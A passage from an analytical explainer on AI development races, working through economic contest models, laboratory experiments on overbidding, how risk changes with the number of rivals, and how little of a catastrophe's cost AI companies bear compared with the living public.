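| 3 | 7% | 33% | 56% | 60% |
| 10 | 19% | 63% | 81% | 83% |
| 30 | 42% | 83% | 93% | 94% |

For small prizes, the odds of a catastrophe are about a × v/4, so doubling the decisiveness, a, raises them as much as doubling the prize, v. For large prizes, the odds approach a/2 and depend almost entirely on decisiveness. If a is 1, the risk cannot exceed a third however large the prize, but if a is 30, a prize worth only a tenth of the loss from a catastrophe produces a risk of 42%.

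Polborn shows that for any positive prize, total recklessness is the only equilibrium once decisiveness, a, is high enough. Greater decisiveness makes winning more sensitive to a small lead without adding to what a catastrophe would destroy. At high enough a, each contestant could become almost certain of winning by being very slightly less careful than the other, however careful they both are.

For a tiny prize, this requires an extremely decisive contest. If the loosest restraints carry a 50% risk, total recklessness becomes the only equilibrium when a passes 2.4 for v = 10, 6 for v = 1, 42 for v = 0.1, and 402 for v = 0.01. A contestant 5% stronger than its rival wins 89% of the time at a = 42, and one just 0.5% stronger wins 88% of the time at a = 402. A patent or a first strike might be that decisive, but a market in which customers can switch to the second-best product probably isn't.

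Decisiveness has a similar effect in other models. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) model countries that trade off safety against performance and find that more decisive races are usually more dangerous.

Even with the same prize, the risk of catastrophe can rise if scores have more influence on who wins. In Armstrong and colleagues' race, the team with the highest score (capability minus safety) always wins. Suppose instead that a team's chance of winning is proportional to e^(κ × score), as in Gan's contest. Take two equally capable teams that know they are equal and regard losing as no better than a catastrophe. Winning is worth s to a team, where s is its safety level and also its chance of avoiding catastrophe if it wins. If both teams start at the same s and one cuts its level slightly, its chance of winning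 rises by κ/4 times the cut. Winning is then worth less by the size of the cut, but this matters only if the team wins, which happens about half the time. The gain and the loss balance when s = 2/κ. Both teams therefore choose full safety when κ is 2 or less, but the risk is 50% when κ is 4 and 80% when κ is 10.

The relationship can reverse when one team is well ahead. If the leader's capability is 1 higher, as much as a team could gain by abandoning safety altogether, the risk is 15% at κ = 4 and about 19% at κ = 8, but only 5% at κ = 100. In a very decisive race, a follower that far behind has almost no chance of winning, so the leader can be careful without much risk of losing.

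Emery-Xu and colleagues also find that risk is lower when states can see each other's capabilities than when each knows only its own, except in highly decisive races. Armstrong and colleagues' race is an exception because the smallest lead decides the outcome.

### The prize in Gan's model

Gan varies the prize while holding κ at its fitted value. Prize shares m of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 correspond to prizes of 1, 3 and 9 times B, the value of a single company without the prize. The welfare losses in the table follow from Gan's payoff formula.

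| Prize | Prize share (m) | Research share in the race | Risk in the race | Probability gap (points) | Welfare loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 0.25 | 8% | 49% | 43 | 1.3B |
| 3B | 0.5 | 50% | 75% | 69 | 3.3B |
| 9B | 0.75 | 95% | 81% | 76 | 7.4B |

The joint optimum has a risk of 6% in every row because the planner's hurdle doesn't depend on the prize. As in Polborn's contest, the probability gap grows quickly at first and then more slowly, while the welfare loss more than doubles from each row to the next.

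Part of the slowing is an artefact, because the companies in the last row have reached the 95% limit on research. But the incentive to race levels off too. The racing hurdle for a month's delay is 4.5% in the first row, 8.25% in the second and 12% in the third. It can't exceed about 16%, because m can't be more than 1.

Decisiveness has no such limit in this model either. Doubling κ raises the risk to 81%, and doubling it again would take the hurdle to about 31% at the baseline prize. A forecast of the race's danger based on how much money AI will make therefore omits a factor at least as important, the share of that money that would go to whoever arrives a month earlier.

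### What people do in laboratory contests

These figures assume that contestants work out their best choice and make it. Economists have tested this assumption in simple contests many times, and people usually compete harder than the theory predicts.

In the standard experiment, each participant spends part of a sum of money on a chance to win a prize. The chance of winning is the participant's share of everyone's spending, as in a lottery, so a is 1. Nobody gets back what they spend. In equilibrium, each of N participants spends (N − 1)/N² times the value of the prize. Millner and Pratt ran the first such experiment in 1989, with pairs competing for $8. In equilibrium, each participant would have spent $2, but the average was significantly higher.

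*Overbidding and Heterogeneous Behavior in Contest Experiments* (Sheremeta, 2013) reviewed 30 contest experiments. Participants spent significantly more than the equilibrium amount in 28 of them. The median excess was 72%, and the excess in those 28 studies ranged from 10% to 256%. In several studies, participants lost money on average.

All spending in such a contest is waste from the participants' point of view, so a planner would have them spend nothing. In the $8 contest, equilibrium spending totals $4, so the theory predicts a gap of $4. With 72% overspending, the gap would be $6.88.

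How much people overspend depends on the design of the experiment. In one of Sheremeta's experiments, four people competed for a prize of 120, and the equilibrium was to spend 22.5 each. Participants with a budget of 60 spent 29.3 on average, and those with a budget of 40 spent 21. Random choices would have averaged 30 and 20. Mistakes can therefore explain much of the overspending, because a participant with a large budget has more room to err upwards than downwards. The two studies that found no significant overspending both gave participants small budgets relative to the prize. *Overbidding and heterogeneous behavior in contest experiments* (Chowdhury and Marini, 2024) reports that later work on the same 30 studies found that overspending rises with the budget only up to a point and then falls.

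In an experiment by Lim and colleagues, the excess also rose with the number of participants, from 30% with two to 61% with four and 230% with nine.

Mistakes probably aren't the whole explanation, because some people seem to enjoy winning for its own sake. At the end of another experiment, Sheremeta asked participants to compete for a prize of zero and told them they would have to pay whatever they spent. More than 40% spent something, and those people also tended to spend more when the prize was real. He cautions that some may have been confused or felt that the experimenter expected them to spend.

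Chowdhury, Kovenock and Mukherjee (2024), in *Experimental Research on Contests*, report that overspending doesn't reliably appear in two-person contests that the higher spender always wins, or in tournaments where the best combination of effort and luck wins. The 72% figure comes from lotteries, so it's a poor guide to a race between two rivals in which the higher spender nearly always wins.

People usually overspend less as they repeat a contest, but Chowdhury and colleagues cite experiments with multi-stage contests (sieges and tugs-of-war) in which they didn't. In the two-stage contest of *Feedback in Dynamic Contests* (2025), participants spent more than the whole prize about 10% of the time, which never happens in equilibrium. One possible reason is that people who had spent a lot in the first stage were reluctant to write it off. A race to develop a dangerous technology also has several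 stages, and its participants may not get a second try.

### What overspending implies for the gap

These results can't simply be added to the risks in Polborn's table, because spending money in a laboratory experiment differs from loosening restraints on a dangerous technology. The effect on those risks depends on why people overspend.

Suppose people overspend because winning is worth more to them than the money. In a lottery contest, equilibrium spending is proportional to the prize, so people who spend 72% more than the equilibrium amount are behaving as if the prize were 72% larger. If the two contestants in Polborn's contest also behaved this way, with a = 3 and the joint loss still based on the prize's true value, the safest equilibrium would change as follows.

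| Prize (v) | Predicted risk | Risk with the prize overvalued by 72% | Predicted joint loss | Joint loss with overvaluing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 6.7% | 10.6% | 0.14 | 0.22 |
| 1 | 33% | 41% | 1 | 1.23 |
| 10 | 56% | 57% | 6.7 | 6.9 |

Enthusiasm for winning affects the risk substantially when the prize is small but hardly at all when it is large, because by then the risk has levelled off. If this enthusiasm is the main reason for overspending, the gap would be larger than predicted at every prize level but would increase more slowly with the prize.

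A desire to come out ahead of others would be more dangerous. In an experiment that Sheremeta describes, 67% of participants behaved as if they cared about how their earnings compared with other people's. A catastrophe that strikes everyone equally leaves nobody ahead, so a contestant who cared only about the comparison would lose nothing from it in a level race. Such a contestant would want to relax its precautions whenever that improved its chance of winning. Two of them would end up taking no precautions at all, whatever the prize.

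Mistakes in opposite directions don't cancel out, because the least cautious contestant sets the risk. Suppose two contestants both aim for a 33% risk, but each independently misses by 10 percentage points, upwards or downwards with equal probability. At least one of them errs upwards three times in four, so the average risk is 38%. These experiments find large differences between participants with identical incentives as regularly as they find overspending, so this effect could matter even where average behaviour matches the theory.

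Contestants might not learn to correct such errors, because overspending in these contests reduces their earnings fairly little, as Sheremeta points out. In the four-person contest for a prize of 120, a participant who spends twice the equilibrium amount while the others stick to it still expects to earn 3, compared with 7.5 in equilibrium. In Polborn's contest with v = 1, a contestant that raises its risk from 33% to 40% lowers its own expected payoff by only 0.02 but its rival's by 0.18.

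The lottery experiments also contain no shared disaster. Walker and Gardner (1992) included one in *Probabilistic Destruction of Common Pool Resources*, where groups drew on a shared resource that overuse could destroy. When the equilibrium involved a significant probability of destruction, every group destroyed the resource, usually quickly. Even when a completely safe equilibrium offered nearly the best possible returns, the groups didn't settle on it.

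This is a problem for the figures in Polborn's table, which all describe the safest equilibrium. If real contestants can't coordinate on it, the size of the prize matters less than the table suggests.

An experiment modelled on the AI race suggests that people may also respond only weakly to the stakes. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, had 338 people play in pairs as rival companies. In each round, a player chose safe development, which moved it one step forward, or unsafe development, which moved it one and a half steps and paid more immediately. After five rounds, each further round had a 20% chance of ending the race. The player who was ahead at the end won 100 units of experimental money, but a winner could suffer a setback and lose everything it had earned. The probability of a setback rose with the winner's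 share of unsafe rounds, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the version of the experiment.

For a player who always chose unsafe development and won, raising the maximum risk from 60% to 90% cut the chance of keeping the winnings from 40% to 10%. This made winning worth only a quarter as much, yet the frequency of unsafe choices did not differ significantly between the two versions. Players were more likely to choose unsafe development if their opponent had just done so, and they tended to choose it more when they were behind. Fernández Domingos and Han found these two patterns in exploratory analysis, not in their planned tests. A setback in their game hurt only the winner (or both players in a tie), so the experiment doesn't show how people respond to a shared catastrophe.

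Some laboratory findings point towards a smaller gap. Sheremeta reports that people who dislike risk or losses spend less in contests, and both traits might matter more when the possible loss is a catastrophe instead of a few dollars. In experiments by Cason and colleagues, pairs of contestants who could talk to each other usually agreed to spend almost nothing. Nobody's survival was at stake, but the experiments show that talking can stop rivals from trying to outspend each other, even when the prize stays the same.

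## How does the gap change with the number of rivals?

Economists disagree about whether adding rivals beyond the second makes a race more dangerous. Polborn finds that a race is most dangerous with two rivals, as long as each contestant would gain no more from the prize than it would lose in a catastrophe. In Gan's model, adding a third company raises the risk and adding a fourth raises it further. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that risk rises with the number of firms.

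A contestant that takes slightly less precaution improves its chance of winning but puts itself in more danger. Adding a rival usually weakens both effects, and the models differ mainly in which effect weakens faster.

### Why two rivals can be the worst case

A single contestant in Polborn's contest takes no risk, because it wins the prize whatever it does. Risk first appears when there are two contestants. The table shows the risk in the safest equilibrium when the decisiveness a is 3.

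| Prize (v) | 2 contestants | 3 contestants | 5 contestants | 10 contestants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 6.7% | 6.1% | 4.7% | 3.4% |
| 1 | 33% | 33% | 29% | 21% |
| 10 | 56% | 61% | 62% | 57% |
| 100 | 60% | 66% | 70% | 71% |

With two evenly matched contestants, loosening restraints by 1% adds 0.75 percentage points to a contestant's chance of winning. With ten, it adds only 0.27 points, because a small advantage is less likely to be enough to beat everyone else.

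Loosening raises a contestant's chance of losing 1, plus its share of the prize, in a catastrophe. In an ordinary pollution problem, each polluter suffers a smaller share of the harm as their number grows, so each pollutes more. Polborn points out that this doesn't apply to a contestant's own death: "dead is dead, no matter how many other players die." When v is 0.1, a contestant's loss from a catastrophe falls only from 1.05 to 1.01 as the number of contestants rises from two to ten. The gain from loosening falls much more, by almost two thirds, so contestants are more careful.

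When v is 10, most of what a contestant would lose is its chance at the prize, and that chance shrinks as rivals arrive. A third contestant lowers the loss from 6 to 4.3, a fall of 28%, but lowers the gain from loosening by only 11%. The risk therefore rises at first. By Polborn's formula, it is highest when the number of contestants is close to

N = 1 + √(1 + v),

which is about 4 when v is 10 and 11 when v is 100.

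Polborn considers v of at most 1 a mild assumption. A contestant with v = 1 would be willing to swap a safe life without the prize for a 50% chance of the prize and a 50% chance of the catastrophe, and few people would accept that gamble. But a company that treats a catastrophe as no worse than bankruptcy can easily have a higher v. In Gan's baseline, the prize is worth three times what a losing company keeps, so v is 3.

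The table's figures for five and ten contestants at v = 0.1, and for ten at v = 1, are higher than the formula gives. The formula ignores large steps, which would benefit a contestant in those cases. Polborn's proof that two rivals are the worst case relies on the formula for every N, so it doesn't strictly cover these cases, but the risk still falls with N in all of them.

### Ten contestants have to trust nine others

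The table covers the case where the contestants settle on the safest equilibrium. That case is less plausible with ten contestants than with two, because the least careful contestant sets the risk for everybody.

Suppose v is 0.1 and each contestant has a 5% chance of ignoring the equilibrium and dropping all its restraints, which creates a 50% risk of catastrophe. If the others stay as careful as before, the overall risk is 11% with two contestants, 12% with three and 22% with ten. This small chance of recklessness is enough to reverse the result.

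Laboratory evidence supports this, since overspending rose with group size in the experiment by Lim and colleagues. As a rough guide, if contestants in Polborn's contest overvalued a prize of 0.1 by the same percentages that Lim's participants overspent, the risk would be 8.4% with two contestants, 8.1% with four and 10.1% with nine. If they didn't overvalue the prize, the risk would fall from 6.7% with two contestants to 3.6% with nine.

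A larger field also makes it more likely that somebody will act if you don't. In the numerical example of Tan's deployment problem, if you have one rival who would deploy with probability one half if you didn't, you would deploy for any prize above 6.7. With four such rivals, the chance that at least one deploys is 94%, and your threshold falls to 1.8. The jointly optimal threshold rises from 23.3 to 56.7, so the range of prizes for which you would deploy against the group's interest widens at both ends.

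There is little direct evidence on how AI systems behave as the number of rivals grows. In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had language models play the racing game that Fernández Domingos and Han designed for people. Across groups of three to five, the frequency of unsafe choices didn't rise or fall steadily with group size, and the pattern differed between models. Some models could recall the rules but lost track of the state of the race. Like the original, this game has no shared catastrophe.

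### One common danger or several separate ones

In Polborn's contest, the technology has one unknown danger point, which is the same for everyone. Ten bombs of the same size are therefore no more dangerous than one, because either they all ignite the atmosphere or none does. If the bombs differ in size, the risk depends only on the largest.

Suppose instead that each contestant's technology could fail independently, and that any failure would be a catastrophe for all. With a = 1 and v = 0.1, each contestant would choose the same risk as when they share one danger point: 2.3% with two contestants, 2.1% with three and 0.9% with ten. With a shared danger point, these are also the total risks. With independent failures, the total risk is 4.6% with two contestants, 6.2% with three and 8.5% with ten. It rises because the risk from additional contestants outweighs the extra care each one takes.

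Gan considers two ways of adding a company. In the main version, the industry's total hazard at a given research share doesn't depend on the number of companies, so each of four companies produces a quarter of it. In the second version, each company's hazard stays the same, so adding a fourth company raises the total by a third. The last two columns follow from Gan's formulas for the second version.

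| Companies | Research share, total hazard fixed | Risk | Research share, hazard fixed per company | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11% | 53% | 34% | 55% |
| 3 | 50% | 75% | 50% | 75% |
| 4 | 95% | 81% | 44% | 83% |
| 5 | 95% | 81% | 34% | 87% |

When the total hazard is fixed, adding a company makes every company race harder. Each company counts a smaller part of the hazard, so its hurdle for a month's delay rises from 5% with two companies to 8.3% with three and 10.6% with four. The risk stops rising at four companies only because they have reached the limit on research.

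When hazard is fixed per company, the companies slow down once there are more than three, as in Polborn's contest, but total risk keeps rising because there are more of them. Gan finds that total risk rises with each added company, from one to five, though this numerical result may not hold for other inputs.

Polborn's and Gan's formulas have more in common than their conclusions suggest. If v is the prize divided by what a losing company keeps, the incentive to race in both models contains the term

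(N − 1)v / (N(N + v)).

Polborn multiplies this term by the decisiveness a. Gan also multiplies it by a constant when the hazard per company is fixed. At v = 3, the term is 0.30 with two companies, 0.33 with three, 0.32 with four and 0.30 with five, which is why the companies in the right-hand columns race hardest when there are three.

When the total hazard is fixed, each company controls only 1/N of it, so Gan multiplies the same term by N. The incentive therefore rises with every new company. Polborn's result differs from Gan's main result because of this factor of N, not because they view competition differently.

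Gan holds the total hazard fixed to isolate the change in incentives, and says that this doesn't estimate how much danger a real new company would add. If the new company has its own computers and models, it is usually more natural to start by holding the hazard per company fixed.

### When only the winner can cause the catastrophe

In Armstrong and colleagues' model of a race, a team's cuts to safety hurt it only if it wins. Each team is less likely to win in a larger field, so it takes less care. If no team knows any team's capability, including its own, a small cut in safety raises a team's chance of winning by the same amount however many teams there are. In that case, with e = 1 and μ = 2, the risk of catastrophe is zero with two teams, 33% with three, 60% with five and 80% with ten.

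Risk also rises with the number of teams when everyone's capability is public. With more teams, the best one usually has a smaller lead, so it can take less precaution without being overtaken. With the same values of e and μ, the risk is 42% with two teams and 67% with five.

The exception is a race in which each team knows only its own capability. In such a race, only weak teams take risks, and adding teams makes a weak winner less likely. If enmity is 0.5 and capability matters a lot (μ = 6), going from two teams to five cuts the risk of catastrophe from 2.1% to 0.5%. If capability matters little (μ = 1), the same change raises the risk from 56% to 72%, because nearly every team is weak enough to take risks.

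Armstrong and colleagues conclude that encouraging teams to merge would usually help. In Polborn's contest, a merger from two contestants to one removes the risk, but a merger from three to two raises it slightly when the prize is small.

### Dividing a fixed pool of resources

So far each new rival has brought its own resources. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also consider more firms sharing the same pool of resources, which each firm can use for speed or safety. With more firms, more of the pool goes to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more dangerous. According to UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of the three economists work, each firm gives a larger share of its resources to speed as others enter.

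An example simpler than their model shows how this can happen. Firms divide 60 units of computing power equally, and each chooses what share of its own to use for speed. A firm's chance of reaching AGI first is its share of all the computing power used for speed. The risk of catastrophe rises linearly with the share of its own computing power that the winner used for speed, from 35% if it used none to 100% if it used all of it. The prize is 100, and every firm loses 100 in a catastrophe.

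| Firms | Share spent on speed | Total spent on speed | Risk | Expected value of AGI to the winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20% | 12 | 48% | 4 |
| 3 | 25% | 15 | 51% | −2.5 |
| 10 | 31% | 19 | 55% | −10 |

If a firm raises its spending on speed by 1%, its chance of winning rises by about 0.25 percentage points with two firms and 0.09 with ten. The extra danger matters only if the firm wins, which happens half the time with two firms and a tenth of the time with ten. Going from two firms to ten therefore cuts the gain in the chance of winning by 64% but the expected harm by 80%, so speed becomes more attractive. The effect levels off, and the share spent on speed never exceeds a third, however many firms compete.

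The last column changes sign between two and three firms, so the critical number that Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues identify is two in this example. With more than two firms, each firm's expected value from racing is negative. With three, each expects to lose 35, but a firm that stopped racing while the other two carried on as before would expect to lose 51. Firms in Tan's "suicide region" also race at an expected loss because stopping would be worse, but that loss results from the size of the prize rather than from an extra firm.

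In the example, risk depends on the share of resources that goes to safety. If a safety programme needed a minimum size to work, dividing the pool among more firms would raise the risk further, even if no firm changed the share it spent on safety.

An entrant with its own resources adds both a rival and to the total resources in the race, so its effect is harder to predict. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner in expectation, but that the effect on risk reverses at the critical number of firms. UChicago Harris reports that extra resources can improve safety when there are few firms, because they can spend more on safety as well as speed. A limit on computing power could therefore make a race more dangerous with two firms but safer with ten.

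### More losers or a larger loss

The welfare loss doesn't always shrink when the risk falls. In Polborn's contest, the probability gap equals the equilibrium risk, which falls as N rises, but the contestants' joint loss is that risk multiplied by N + v, which grows with N. The table again uses v = 0.1 and a = 3. Its last column counts the same ten people in every row, so those who don't compete are outsiders who each lose 1 in a catastrophe.

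| Contestants | Probability gap (points) | Contestants' joint loss | Loss per contestant | Loss to the same ten people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.7 | 0.14 | 0.070 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 6.1 | 0.19 | 0.063 | 0.61 |
| 5 | 4.7 | 0.24 | 0.048 | 0.48 |
| 10 | 3.4 | 0.35 | 0.035 | 0.35 |

The joint loss more than doubles when the number of contestants rises from two to ten, even though the risk halves. With the 2.6% risk from Polborn's formula, the joint loss for ten would be 0.26, still nearly twice the loss for two. The increase comes entirely from counting eight more people's losses. If the same ten people are counted in both cases, the loss falls by about half.

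Gan's model has a similar effect. With total hazard fixed, the risk is 81% and the joint optimum is 6%, whether there are four companies or five. The companies' joint loss still rises from 4.3 to 4.9 times the value of a single company without the prize, because the fifth company also has something to lose.

Both ways of counting are legitimate, but for different purposes. The joint loss measures how much the contestants could gain from an agreement among themselves, and that gain is larger with ten of them. To judge whether a new rival harms society, we should hold the population fixed. A catastrophe that would kill everyone alive threatens a new company's employees whether or not the company exists, so the company's arrival adds no victims. The company's own value adds to the potential loss only if the company created it. Value that came from customers or investors who would otherwise have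 gone to a rival was already at risk.

### Which assumptions fit a real race?

| Model | Assumption that decides the result | Effect of more rivals on risk |
|---|---|---|
| Polborn, v at most 1 | The loosest contestant sets the whole risk, and a contestant's own loss doesn't shrink | Highest with two (tied with three at v = 1), then falls |
| Polborn, v above 1 | Most of what a contestant would lose is its share of the prize, once v is large | With a large prize, rises to a peak and then falls |
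| Gan, total hazard fixed | Each company controls 1/N of the danger | Rises until companies reach the research limit |
| Gan, hazard fixed per company | Each new company adds its own danger | Rises from one to five companies, though each does less research after the third |
| Armstrong and colleagues | Only the winner's precautions matter | Usually rises, but can fall if capability matters a lot and is private |
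| Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues | More firms divide the same resources | Rises, and past a critical number firms race for something of negative value |

In a real race, it is most useful to know whether the contestants' technologies would fail for the same reason. If all the leading AI systems used the same training methods and had the same hidden flaw, another system of equal strength would add little danger, as in Polborn's contest. But if each company could lose control of its system for a different reason, the risks would add up. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* leaves this open and compares two rules for combining the contestants' safety levels into one risk.

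*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) compares two competing firms with the same two firms maximising their joint profit. Competition is more likely to make them deploy too early when their technologies are similar, because a firm whose own system is safe then has more reason to expect that its rival's system is also safe and will take its customers. But when one firm's launch would reveal whether the other's system is safe, and private testing is unreliable, each may wait for the other to go first, so the presence of a second firm can lead to too little deployment instead of too much.

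The effect of a new rival also depends on where its resources come from. A start-up that hires researchers and rents chips away from existing companies is close to the case modelled by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, where the pool of resources is fixed. A state that builds its own data centres and trains its own staff is closer to Gan's version in which the hazard per company is fixed.

The value of v depends on who makes the decisions and what they think they would lose. Executives who give full weight to their own deaths probably have a v below 1. A board that thinks only about shareholders, who can lose no more than their investment, could have a v of 3 or 10. Polborn's claim that two rivals are the worst case applies to the executives but not to the board.

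Finally, applying these comparisons requires knowing how far apart the contestants are. In all of them except those in Armstrong and colleagues' race, the added rival is as strong as the existing ones. A tenth company that is years behind the leader hardly changes the leader's chance of winning, so it gives the leader little reason to hurry. But it could still cause a catastrophe by itself if its weaker technology were dangerous enough.

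## How much of the loss falls on the living public?

The planners in Polborn's and Gan's models count only the contestants. But if a catastrophe killed everyone, nearly all the victims would be outsiders, such as customers, neighbours and people in countries without AI companies.

### The share a contestant counts

Suppose contestant i would lose D_i in a catastrophe, and all the outsiders now alive would lose L in total. A contestant that cares only about itself counts this share of the harm:

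D_i / (D_1 + … + D_N + L)

In the example with A, B and 1,000 outsiders, everyone would lose 100. A therefore counts 100 out of 100,200, or about 0.1%.

If A and B reached a perfect agreement and acted as one, they would take into account 200 of the total loss of 100,200, or 0.2%. With N identical contestants, an agreement multiplies the share of the loss they consider by N. It makes them account for the harm they do to each other, but not for L. The public may still benefit, because any risk the contestants remove for their own sake is removed for everyone.

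### What companies and the public could lose

Anthropic was worth roughly $1.75 trillion at the end of its first day of trading in November 2026, according to ABC News' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion* (2026) gives OpenAI's latest target valuation as $1.25 trillion. SpaceX, which has an AI division, is worth about $1.95 trillion. The three together come to about $5 trillion, which overstates the value of their AI businesses because SpaceX's valuation includes its rocket business.

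To compare this with lives, economists use the value of a statistical life, which they estimate from what people pay to avoid small risks of death. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to remove a 1-in-10,000 chance of death, that value is $10 million, the total they would pay to prevent one death on average. The US Department of Transportation uses $14.2 million for 2025.

Poorer people can afford to pay less to reduce their risk of death. Viscusi and Masterman (2017), in *Income Elasticities and Global Values of a Statistical Life*, adjusted the value of a statistical life for income in 189 countries and got figures from $45,000 to $18.3 million. A formula in a World Bank road-safety paper (2025) gives about $1.1 million for an income of $13,000 a year, close to the world average income.

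The next table applies three of these values to all 8.2 billion people.

| Value per life | Total for everyone | Share counted by one company worth $1.75 trillion | Share counted by three companies worth $5 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| $45,000 (poorest country) | $370 trillion | 0.5% | 1.3% |
| $1.1 million (average income) | $9,000 trillion | 0.02% | 0.06% |
| $14.2 million (US value) | $116,000 trillion | 0.0015% | 0.004% |

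In the middle row, a company counts about 1/5,000 of the harm, and a perfect agreement among the three would raise that to about 1/1,800.

The totals in the second column are useful only as weights. They apply the price people pay for small reductions in risk to certain death, and nobody could pay such sums. Adjusting for income also gives a poor person's death less weight than a rich person's, which reflects what each can pay, not how much their lives matter. The last row weighs all lives equally at the American value.

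The shares move almost in proportion to each input, so doubling a company's value or halving the value of a life roughly doubles the company's share. If the catastrophe killed one person in ten instead of everyone, the shares in the middle row would rise about tenfold, to 0.2% and 0.6%. If it killed everyone, the three companies would have to be worth about $90 trillion, 18 times their current value, for the industry's share in that row to reach 1%. The uncertainty spans several orders of magnitude, but the share is small across the whole range.

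### Adding the public to Gan's race

Gan notes that losses outside the companies' own stakes would change the standard but doesn't calculate the effect. We can do so by adding L to the planner's objective. Let W be the value of the industry, T the length of the takeoff period and H the cumulative hazard. If outsiders gain nothing from an earlier arrival, the planner maximises

e^(−H) × (e^(−rT) × W + L).

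Delaying by a month loses a fraction r of the industry's discounted value but lowers the risk to everything in the brackets. The planner keeps delaying until the value of a month falls to

r × f, where f = e^(−rT) × W / (e^(−rT) × W + L).

Here f is the industry's share of everything at stake. When L is zero, f is 1 and the planner's hurdle equals the companies' joint hurdle of 0.25% a month. When f is 1%, the planner's hurdle is 0.0025% a month, so the racing hurdle of 8.25% is 3,300 times the planner's instead of 33 times.

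Applying the new hurdle to Gan's baseline hardly changes the probability gap, because the joint optimum had already cut the risk to 6%.

| Industry's share of what is at stake | Planner's hurdle, % a month | Takeoff (months) | Risk | Gap from the 75% race (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% (joint optimum) | 0.25 | 69 | 5.8% | 69 |
| 10% | 0.025 | 99 | 3.0% | 72 |
| 1% | 0.0025 | 131 | 2.7% | 72 |
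| 0.05% | 0.000125 | 177 | 2.7% | 72 |

Even a planner who cared about nothing except survival could remove only about 3 of the 6 remaining points by slowing research. The takeoff period starts with an AI already in use, which carries a hazard of about 0.24% in the first month. Safety research reduces this hazard over time, but it still adds up to 2.7% over all later months. The planner in this model can't lower that total because they can't withdraw the AI or increase safety research.

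The risks in the table are more believable than the delays. A 131-month takeoff assumes that compute keeps doubling every six months for 11 years, growing about four-million-fold, while the companies use almost none of it to make AI more capable.

At $9,000 trillion for everyone alive, the last 3 points are worth about $280 trillion, more than 50 times the value of the three companies. Yet the companies' agreement, made purely for their own benefit, would reduce the public's risk by about 96% of the most that any slowdown could achieve. The agreement would be worth less than $3 trillion to the companies and about $6,000 trillion to the public.

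The agreement does this well because the companies in Gan's model are patient. If they discounted the future at 2.75% a month instead of 0.25%, their joint optimum would leave a 33% risk. A planner who also counted the public, with the industry making up 1% of the stakes, would still cut the risk to about 3%, so ignoring the public would add 30 percentage points to the risk instead of 3. But if nobody could delay AI by more than 12 months, the companies acting together and the planner would both use all 12 months and accept the same 47% risk.

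The public's share of the loss therefore depends on how much the contestants would lose by waiting together. That share was far larger in Tan's deployment problem, where waiting for safer technology wasn't an option. If outsiders would gain from an earlier arrival, for example through new medicines, the planner's hurdle in Gan's race would be higher than r × f and might exceed r.

### What people now alive would pay for safety

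A more direct measure of the public's stake is how much it would be worth spending to reduce the risk. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, starts with a 1% risk of death. If a life is worth $10 million, avoiding that risk is worth $100,000 to each American, more than US annual output per person (about $85,000). For all 330 million Americans, that comes to $33 trillion. A company worth $1.75 trillion that counted only its own value would pay at most $17.5 billion to avoid the same risk, about 1/1,900 as much.

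How much to spend also depends on what the money achieves. In Jones's model, a typical person chooses how much income to give up for safety before a single moment of danger. At the optimum, the ratio of safety spending to consumption is the product of three numbers: the percentage fall in risk from spending 1% more, the risk itself, and the value of a life measured in years of consumption. With cautious guesses for each, the product is

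0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8%.

The full model assumes that the danger comes after ten years, that spending can remove at most half of the 1% risk, and that spending one year's GDP would remove half of that removable risk. The best plan is then to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for a decade, even though this lowers the risk only from 1% to 0.67%.

| Change from the baseline | Best yearly spending, % of GDP |
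|---|---|
| None | 15.8 |
| Risk of 0.5% instead of 1% | 8.3 |
| Risk of 2% | 23.2 |
| Money can remove a fifth of the risk instead of half | 5.9 |
| A year's GDP removes a fifth of the removable risk instead of half | 7.2 |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3 |
| The danger comes after 20 years | 10.2 |

These figures all give no weight to future generations. Jones also ran 10 million simulations with inputs drawn from wide ranges. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP and was at least 1% in 65% of the simulations. It was zero in 33%, because the risk was very low or money did little to reduce it. If the baseline risk were 0.1% instead of 1%, for instance, even the first dollar wouldn't be worth spending.

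The effectiveness of spending is the weakest input, since nobody has measured how much risk a given budget would remove. Jones's comparison with Covid-19 doesn't settle this. The United States gave up about 4% of GDP in response to a mortality risk of around 0.3%, but he says there is little reason to think this was the right amount. In an interview with Gilson (2026), he put optimal spending on AI risk at at least 1% of American GDP, or more than $310 billion a year, and said this was far above current spending.

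*How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* (Shulman and Thornley, 2024) applies the rules that American agencies already use for things like road safety. It combines published estimates of the risks from AI, engineered pandemics and nuclear war, and concludes that an American has about a 1% chance of dying in one of these catastrophes in the next decade. That is roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

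Shulman and Thornley then consider a set of programmes that would cost less than $400 billion over the decade and lower the risk of a catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. They define a catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion of the world's 9 billion people, so the programmes would save about 180,000 American lives on average. At $7 million each, the lowest official value, this comes to $1.27 trillion. Discounting it by 7% a year for ten years leaves $646 billion, of which about $517 billion would go to Americans already alive. The programmes therefore pass the test even on assumptions chosen to make them look bad. With a reduction of 0.5 points, which they think more likely, a value of $11.8 million per life and a discount rate of 3%, the benefits are over 20 times the cost.

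Three AI companies worth $5 trillion would value the same 0.1-point reduction at only $5 billion, so they would reject a programme that easily passes the test for the American public.

Most of the $400 billion would go on pandemics, with at most about $10 billion for AI safety and governance. The reduction in risk is also a judgment, as in Jones's model, and neither paper estimates the benefit of slowing down AI. Both papers show that the living public would gain from much more precaution than it now gets, but we can't use them to work out the size of the gap in a particular race.

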